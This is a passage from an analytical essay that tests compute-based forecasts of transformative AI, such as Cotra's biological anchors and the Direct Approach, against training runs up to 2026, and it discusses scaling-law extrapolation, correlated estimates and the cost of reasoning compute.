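Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagree on this point. Yudkowsky suspected that a GPT-like model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to that design was a strong contender for transformative AI, especially with decades to improve it. Settling the disagreement requires evidence about how artificial networks behave as they grow, which facts about the brain can't provide. Even the biological bound therefore depends on the measurements behind the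 extrapolation method.

### The case against extrapolation

Researchers have trained hundreds of models to measure how loss falls with compute, and anyone with enough money can check the results. But estimating the compute needed for a transformative model requires extrapolating far beyond them. The Direct Approach's default upper bound is about ten orders of magnitude above GPT-4's training compute.

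Kaplan's scaling law failed over a much shorter extrapolation. It implied a poor split of compute between model size and training text for Gopher, a training run only about 2,000 times larger than any that Kaplan and colleagues could have used. But this was an error about allocating compute, so it doesn't show that predictions of loss also fail over so short a range.

The Direct Approach also assumes a link between loss and ability, and two of its main inputs come from a poll of Epoch AI's staff. Yudkowsky joked that Cotra's adjustable rate of algorithmic progress let her arrive at a respectable date. The Direct Approach gives Barnett and Besiroglu at least as much room for adjustment.

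Their best defence is that others can replace these inputs. Sempere says that once the analytical method exists, commissioning forecasts to feed into it isn't hard. Experiments could do better than forecasts for some inputs, such as the slowdown factor and the rate at which loss falls on scientific papers. Each larger training run also tests the scaling law a little further from the original data.

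The required length of text is harder to determine. Experiments can measure the length at which a model's writing stops passing as human, but not the length it would have to reach before the economy changed. Cotra has the same problem with the horizon, because researchers can measure how much feedback a model needs to learn a particular task but still have to decide which tasks a transformative model must learn. Better neuroscience would narrow her estimate of the brain's processing power, but it wouldn't show which tasks those are.

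### Comparing machines with nature

Cotra allows for machines being less efficient than brains by using Christiano's estimates that human artefacts are 10 to 1,000 times worse than natural ones in energy use and 1,000 to 100,000 times worse in manufacturing cost. She chose the low end of both ranges, a factor of 10 for running a model and 1,000 for training it in the lifetime anchor.

The middle of the first range, on a logarithmic scale, is a factor of 100. Using 100 instead of 10 would raise her medium-horizon median from 3 × 10^34 to about 2 × 10^36 FLOP. Using 1,000, the top of the range, would raise it to about 10^38.

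It isn't clear that ratios between other technologies and their biological counterparts apply to AI. Alexander mentions telescopes, which form images in the same way as eyes but differ from them by orders of magnitude in every important respect. The ratio also depends on which artefacts one picks and what one measures. For example, a plane does worse than a bird on fuel per kilometre but far better on load, since it can carry 300 passengers.

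Cotra also compared AI systems with animals. AlphaStar uses about as much computation as a honeybee's brain, and she considered the two about equally impressive. Alexander questions what abilities are being compared, since bees don't play StarCraft. Karnofsky cites a more specific attempt by Guille Costa of Open Philanthropy, who listed the most impressive honeybee abilities he could find and concluded that AI could apparently match them. This is some evidence that machines aren't thousands of times less efficient than small brains. But a human brain has at least 100,000 times as many synapses as a bee's, so extending the analogy to humans also requires a long extrapolation.

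Scaling laws have far smaller measured errors than biological analogies. In the corrected fit by Besiroglu and colleagues, the standard error of the irreducible loss is less than 2% of its value, whereas Christiano's ratios are uncertain by a factor of 100. This comparison makes scaling laws look more reliable than they are, because even that small error exceeds the reducible loss that the Direct Approach has to predict. The standard error also assumes that the formula has the right shape, which the fit can't establish for models trained with billions of times more compute.

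The measurements are therefore much better evidence about the next few orders of magnitude of compute than about the final few before transformative AI. Christiano's ratios are crude at every scale, but their errors don't grow as training runs get larger.

### Do the estimates confirm each other?

If two unrelated methods gave similar requirements, each would make the other more believable. Alexander considers whether this applies to Cotra's dates, since four of her six anchors give a date within 20 years of 2050, and forecasters on the website Metaculus had a median of 2052. But these estimates may not be independent, because the forecasters could have read Cotra's report, and four of her anchors use the same processing power and the same rule for data.

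The anchors also differ more than their dates suggest. Even without the long-horizon and evolution anchors, the medians range from 10^28 to 3 × 10^34 FLOP. Under Cotra's assumptions about prices, spending and algorithms, the effective compute a developer can afford grows about 2.5-fold a year, so a thousandfold difference in required compute moves the date by less than eight years. When Alexander changed the weights and several other inputs, the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065.

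Astral Codex Ten reports that using only the anchor with a horizon of hours to days gives nearly the same result as combining all six, because the higher and lower anchors roughly cancel out.

Other researchers' estimates aren't independent of Cotra's either. Davidson multiplied her median by ten, and Kokotajlo chose his budget to match it. Barnett's method uses different data, but he knew her work well. Karnofsky's *Replies to Ancient Tweets* answers objections Barnett raised in March 2022 to the claim that every version of the anchors points to transformative AI this century. Epoch AI, whose staff supplied the Direct Approach's inputs, had also published a guide to Cotra's report, on which she gave detailed feedback.

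None of this shows that anyone adjusted a number to agree with hers. But people check surprising results more carefully than expected ones. A researcher who knows that others have proposed 10^35 FLOP will probably look for a mistake if a new method gives 10^50, and may not look as hard if it gives 10^34.

Suppose two researchers each estimate the requirement with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, and both get 10^34 FLOP. If their errors are independent, averaging the exponents reduces the standard deviation to 3 / √2, or about 2.1 orders of magnitude. If their errors have a correlation of r, the average has a standard deviation of 3 × √((1 + r) / 2). The last column of the table gives the chance, before either researcher starts, that the two estimates will be within a factor of ten of each other.

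| Correlation between errors | Standard deviation of the average (OOM) | Chance of agreeing within a factor of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 26% |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 40% |
| 0.95 | 3.0 | 71% |

If two estimates have a correlation of 0.8, the second reduces the uncertainty by only about 5%, yet the two are twice as likely to agree as independent estimates would be. The more correlated two estimates are, the more often they agree and the less evidence their agreement provides. Davidson's median is an extreme case, since almost any error in Cotra's median carries over into his.

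Cotra's median and the Direct Approach's central estimate are the most useful pair to compare, because the Direct Approach doesn't use the size or speed of the brain. Both still assume that training methods like today's will keep working at enormous scale. Adjusted to 2023 algorithms, assuming threefold progress a year until then, Cotra's figure is about 27 times the Direct Approach's, which is fairly close for such different calculations. With the corrected scaling law, the ratio rises to about 2,000, so their apparent agreement depended partly on an error in fitting the original law.

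## What training runs up to 2026 have tested

Since 2020, developers have trained models far larger than GPT-3. The results can be used to check the estimates, regardless of how much forecasters influenced each other. If a developer has trained a system with as much compute as an estimate called for, and that system can't transform the economy, the estimate was too low.

### The largest training runs

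According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Its successor, Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or about 1,700 times GPT-3's compute, in the largest training run for which Epoch AI gives a figure.

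Neither Epoch AI nor the developers give a training compute figure for the closed models of 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but press reports allow a rough calculation for Astra. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 graphics processors. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) says the training lasted 90 to 120 days. Nvidia's Blackwell processors can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at the precision usual for training, and a large run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 100,000 of them would perform about 9 × 10^26 FLOP, or roughly 10^27, over 105 days, the midpoint of the reported range.

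This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three. Extending the fivefold trend from Grok 4 to September 2026 gives about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. A much larger number is unlikely, given how many chips OpenAI has. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the company's entire capacity at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, an earlier Nvidia processor. Running all of them for 105 days at the same 40% utilization would give only about 6 × 10^27 FLOP.

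Some published estimates of training compute are unsuitable for this kind of test. When developers disclosed too little, Epoch AI inferred a language model's training compute from its benchmark scores, so using that estimate to show how ability depends on compute would be circular.

### The runs in terms of 2020 algorithms

Cotra, Davidson and Kokotajlo assume 2020 algorithms in their estimates, so a training run with newer algorithms counts as more compute than it physically used. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, five years of progress would multiply Grok 4's compute by 243. The multiplier would be almost 7,800 if efficiency grew sixfold each year, but only four at the rate Cotra assumed.

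| Training run | Physical FLOP | At Cotra's rate | At 3 a year | At 6 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^27 | 10^29 | 4 × 10^30 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026), rough calculation | 10^27 | 5 × 10^27 | 7 × 10^29 | 5 × 10^31 |

The next table shows each estimate divided by Grok 4's compute in 2020 terms. A number below 1 means that Grok 4's compute exceeds the estimate.

| Estimate with 2020 algorithms | FLOP | Multiple of Grok 4, at 3 a year | Multiple of Grok 4, at 6 a year |
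|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, lifetime anchor | 10^28 | 0.08 | 0.003 |
| Kokotajlo, median | 3 × 10^29 | 2.5 | 0.08 |
| Cotra, short horizon | 10^31 | 80 | 2.6 |
| Davidson, 20% of cognitive tasks | 10^32 | 800 | 26 |
| Cotra, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 250,000 | 7,700 |
| Cotra, anchors combined | 10^35 | 800,000 | 26,000 |
| Davidson, all cognitive tasks | 10^36 | 8 million | 260,000 |

Grok 4 is well past the lifetime anchor's median, fairly close to the short-horizon anchor's, and far below the medians of the higher anchors. If the calculation for Astra is right, Astra is past Kokotajlo's median at either rate of algorithmic progress, and past the short-horizon median at the rate of sixfold a year. At Cotra's rate, however, neither run has reached even the lifetime median.

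Measured against estimates that assume 2023 algorithms, Grok 4's training run is equivalent to 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, or 1.8 × 10^28 FLOP if it grows sixfold each year. Barnett's figure of 10^32 FLOP is 22,000 times the first number and 5,600 times the second. The Direct Approach's central estimate with the corrected scaling law, 2 × 10^30 FLOP, is 440 times the first and 110 times the second.

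### Whether the new systems are transformative

Cotra expected a transformative model to raise world economic growth several-fold, and no such rise had occurred by late 2026. This is good evidence that Grok 4 and earlier models are not transformative, because companies have had more than a year to use them. It is weaker evidence about Astra, which OpenAI began to release only in September 2026. Even Davidson's strict definition of a task that AI can "readily" do allows organisations a year to adapt.

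Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, announced with Astra's release that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. Brockman told an interviewer, more cautiously, that the previous model, Astra or the next one would probably cross most people's threshold for AGI. Both men's companies benefit when people believe such claims. A model could also meet many definitions of AGI without yet changing the economy.

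Data on how researchers use AI are more informative. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was recently doubling about every month. A year at that pace would multiply use by about 4,000, so the pace can't last long. The figure also doesn't measure how much the agents speed up research. In mathematics, the share of preprints that acknowledge AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, while 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. In biology, 17% acknowledge using language models, almost as many as acknowledge specialised tools like AlphaFold.

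Researchers may use AI without saying so, so these shares are probably too low. Even so, they suggest that many scientists find AI useful but few yet credit it with a major part of the work. Similarly, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, they produced nothing its staff could use. It is reasonable to conclude that systems at Grok 4's level are not transformative and that Astra probably isn't either.

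### What this does to each estimate

If that conclusion is right, the median of the lifetime anchor was too low, unless algorithms have improved as slowly as Cotra assumed. Kokotajlo's median also seems too low if algorithms have improved by a factor of six a year, because Grok 4 then used the equivalent of 13 times the compute he thought had an even chance of being enough. If they have improved by a factor of three a year, Grok 4 used less than half his figure, and only the rough calculation for Astra exceeds it.

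Training runs up to 2026 barely change the Direct Approach's estimate. Barnett and Besiroglu's update treats each year without transformative AI as evidence against low compute requirements. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, one more year without transformative AI, with training compute at Grok 4's level, makes a requirement of 10^28 FLOP with 2023 algorithms less than half as likely as before. It makes a requirement of 1.5 × 10^32 FLOP, the central estimate in the original worked case, only about 4% less likely.

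On Davidson's curve, AI can't readily do any new cognitive tasks below 10^30 FLOP. At a factor of three a year, neither Grok 4 nor Astra has reached that point, which is hard to reconcile with how much OpenAI's researchers rely on coding agents. At a factor of six, the curve puts Grok 4 at 5% of tasks and Astra at about 16%. So either effective compute has grown faster than the lower rate implies or the curve starts at too high a level of compute.

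One can also run his model upwards from today's systems, using the 10,000-fold gap between 20% and full automation in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. If Astra could do 20%, full automation would take 7 × 10^33 FLOP at a factor of three a year or 5 × 10^35 at a factor of six. His report places 1% about two orders of magnitude lower on the curve, so if Astra could do only 1%, full automation would take 7 × 10^35 or 5 × 10^37 FLOP. His 10^36 is close to two of these four values, so the evidence so far doesn't contradict it. But the result depends on the share of all cognitive tasks that Astra can do, which nobody has measured.

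If instead Huang is right that Astra is already transformative, the requirement is at most 7 × 10^29 or 5 × 10^31 FLOP, thousands of times below Cotra's combined median. That wouldn't show that her distribution was unreasonable, because she put the chance of a requirement below the lower figure at roughly 15% and below the higher figure at roughly 25%.

### Removing the amounts that have failed

The simplest way to update Cotra's distribution is to remove all the probability below the level that developers have reached, as she did by hand for the smaller runs before 2020. The calculation here uses Grok 4's 10^29 FLOP, at a factor of three a year, and gives each anchor a spread of 3.5 orders of magnitude around its published median:

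1. For each anchor, find the share of its probability above 10^29 FLOP.
2. Multiply that share by the anchor's weight. The products add up to 88%, so the update removes 12% of the total.
3. Divide each product by 0.88 to get the new weight.

| Anchor | Old weight | Share above 10^29 FLOP | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 38% | 2% |
| Short horizon | 20% | 71% | 16% |
| Genome | 10% | 90% | 10% |
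| Medium horizon | 30% | 94% | 32% |
| Long horizon | 15% | 99% | 17% |
| Evolution | 10% | 100% | 11% |
| None of these | 10% | 100% | 11% |

The combined median rises from about 10^35 to about 10^36 FLOP. At a factor of six a year, the update removes 19% of the probability and raises the median to about 3 × 10^36 FLOP.

The estimate rises tenfold despite years of rapid progress because the calculation uses only the fact that transformative AI hasn't arrived, and ignores what the systems can do. A model that helps with research and completes software tasks lasting hours is more surprising if transformative AI needs nine orders of magnitude more compute than if it needs two.

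To account for this, suppose that such abilities are three times as likely to appear at Grok 4's level if the requirement is below 10^33 FLOP as if it is above. Multiplying the remaining probability below 10^33 by three lowers the median to about 8 × 10^32 FLOP, more than 100 times below where it started. The two effects cancel if the ratio is about 1.5. A higher ratio seems easy to defend, so the evidence since 2020 probably lowers Cotra's median, though the size of the drop depends on the ratio, which nobody can measure.

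### What went wrong with the 2020 forecast

In February 2026, Scott Alexander returned to Cotra's report on Astral Codex Ten to ask why its median date, in the 2050s, no longer seemed plausible. He thinks most of the report has held up, because progress has come largely from more compute and forecasters can measure improvements in algorithms as a multiple of compute. He blames the late date on one input, Cotra's assumption that algorithmic efficiency would grow by about 30% a year. Later estimates are about 200% a year, or a factor of three.

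Alexander's numbers come from John Crox, who in 2025 compared the inputs of Davidson's model with Epoch AI's data and projections. Crox found that effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, with physical compute alone growing 3.6-fold. When he ran Davidson's model with the new inputs, it projected AGI in 2030. Alexander also writes that Cotra and Davidson expected total growth of 3.6-fold a year, but their assumptions imply about 2.5-fold.

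Cotra also limited how much algorithms could improve. In her model, the short-horizon compute requirement halved every three years and could fall by at most about two orders of magnitude by 2100. The medium-horizon requirement halved every two years and could fall by at most three orders of magnitude. If algorithms improved by a factor of three a year, they would have improved by 2.4 orders of magnitude by 2025, more than her short-horizon limit through 2100. She might still be right about a transformative task, since nobody can yet measure progress on one.

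Alexander's diagnosis concerns the date of Cotra's forecast and barely affects her compute requirement. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, it will rise from Grok 4's 10^29 FLOP to her median requirement of 10^35 in a little under six years, by about 2031. Somebody who accepts that requirement can therefore expect transformative AI as soon as many of her critics do. Because transformative AI hasn't arrived, Alexander also has to judge her forecast against current opinion about the date, which he says ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

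His claim that METR's results rule out the anchor with a horizon of seconds is less convincing, because METR measures the tasks that a trained model can complete, while Cotra's horizon describes how the model is trained. The compute evidence doesn't rule out the anchor either, since it keeps 71% of its probability in the update above.

He also asks why Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. One reason he cites, from Hobbhahn, is that the model used single values for the rates at which algorithms and computing prices improve. If she had treated those rates as uncertain, a formal sensitivity analysis might have shown how much the model's forecast depended on algorithmic progress.

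Critics of the retrospective doubt that correcting one input would have made the forecast accurate. They argue that if Cotra had assumed faster algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else to keep a date that sounded respectable. Several changes in her 2022 update shortened her timeline, which they take as evidence that the model could already have given a different answer. Alexander replies that she had little freedom on that input because she relied on almost the only study of its kind. He adds that even rounding up the study's rate would have given too late a date, though neither side can prove what she would have done.

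Critics also object to the method of multiplying rough guesses, which works well when each guess is nearly right. If five independent guesses are each wrong by a factor of two, their product is typically wrong by a factor of only about 4.7, because some of the errors cancel. But Cotra's horizon alone could be wrong by a factor of thousands. Critics also reject Alexander's defence that her highest and lowest anchors cancel out. They are right that balancing two implausible numbers doesn't make the one in the middle any more reliable, so the medium-horizon anchor needs its own evidence.

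A forecast can also look accurate even when its method is flawed. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that in about 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg predicted AGI would arrive in the late 2020s, using only the brain's operations per second. Those dates now look better than Cotra's, although their method left out the compute for training, which hers includes.

### Reasoning and run time

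The critics' other main reply is that Yudkowsky was right to predict a new paradigm. Since 2024, much of the improvement has come from training models to reason at length and giving them more compute when they answer. Alexander calls this a kink in the trend, too small to be the kind of break Yudkowsky predicted. The change has made training compute a worse measure of what a system can do.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a very large model released in February 2025, disappointed many people. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. Later that year OpenAI released GPT-5, a better model that used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but relied more on training to reason.

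Developers may still need to scale up training. Epoch AI observed that compute for reasoning training had grown much faster than compute for pre-training, but from a small base. Once reasoning training uses most of the compute, tripling it takes almost as much extra compute as tripling the total. Epoch AI therefore expected this growth to slow within about a year, and GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's use of a record number of processors for Astra fits that prediction.

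Reasoning training also uses compute differently from pre-training. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters generates a million tokens per attempt at a task, and the only feedback is whether it succeeded. Each attempt takes about 2 × 10^17 FLOP to run, so 10^26 FLOP is enough for at most 500 million attempts. Cotra's formula would require about 10^12 data points for a model of that size. The model can learn from so few attempts only because pre-training has already taught it most of what it needs, and 10^26 FLOP of reasoning training isn't interchangeable with 10^26 FLOP of pre-training.

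Training figures leave out the compute used to run a model. In the same example, one attempt costs about 50 cents at the 2023 price of 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. A billion attempts for customers would take 2 × 10^26 FLOP, 40% as much as training Grok 4. According to Infobae, Astra can also have a lead agent send out others to test different solutions in parallel. If it needed 1,000 attempts of this size to finish a task, the task would cost $500, which is cheap for a week of a programmer's work but expensive for an hour. Critics of the idea that run-time compute changes everything likewise argue that extra thinking soon costs more than hiring a person.

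Hardware may relax this limit somewhat. By Epoch AI's measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Comparisons with the older estimates therefore have to treat run time consistently. Someone who judges a system by what it achieves with hours of parallel reasoning should compare it with Davidson's lower range for AI with extra running time, 10^33 to 10^35 FLOP. That is still at least 8,000 times Grok 4's training compute after adjusting for algorithms that improve by a factor of three a year. The factor of six a year comes from benchmark scores, which include any gains from reasoning for longer, so the adjustment counts some extra run-time compute as better algorithms.
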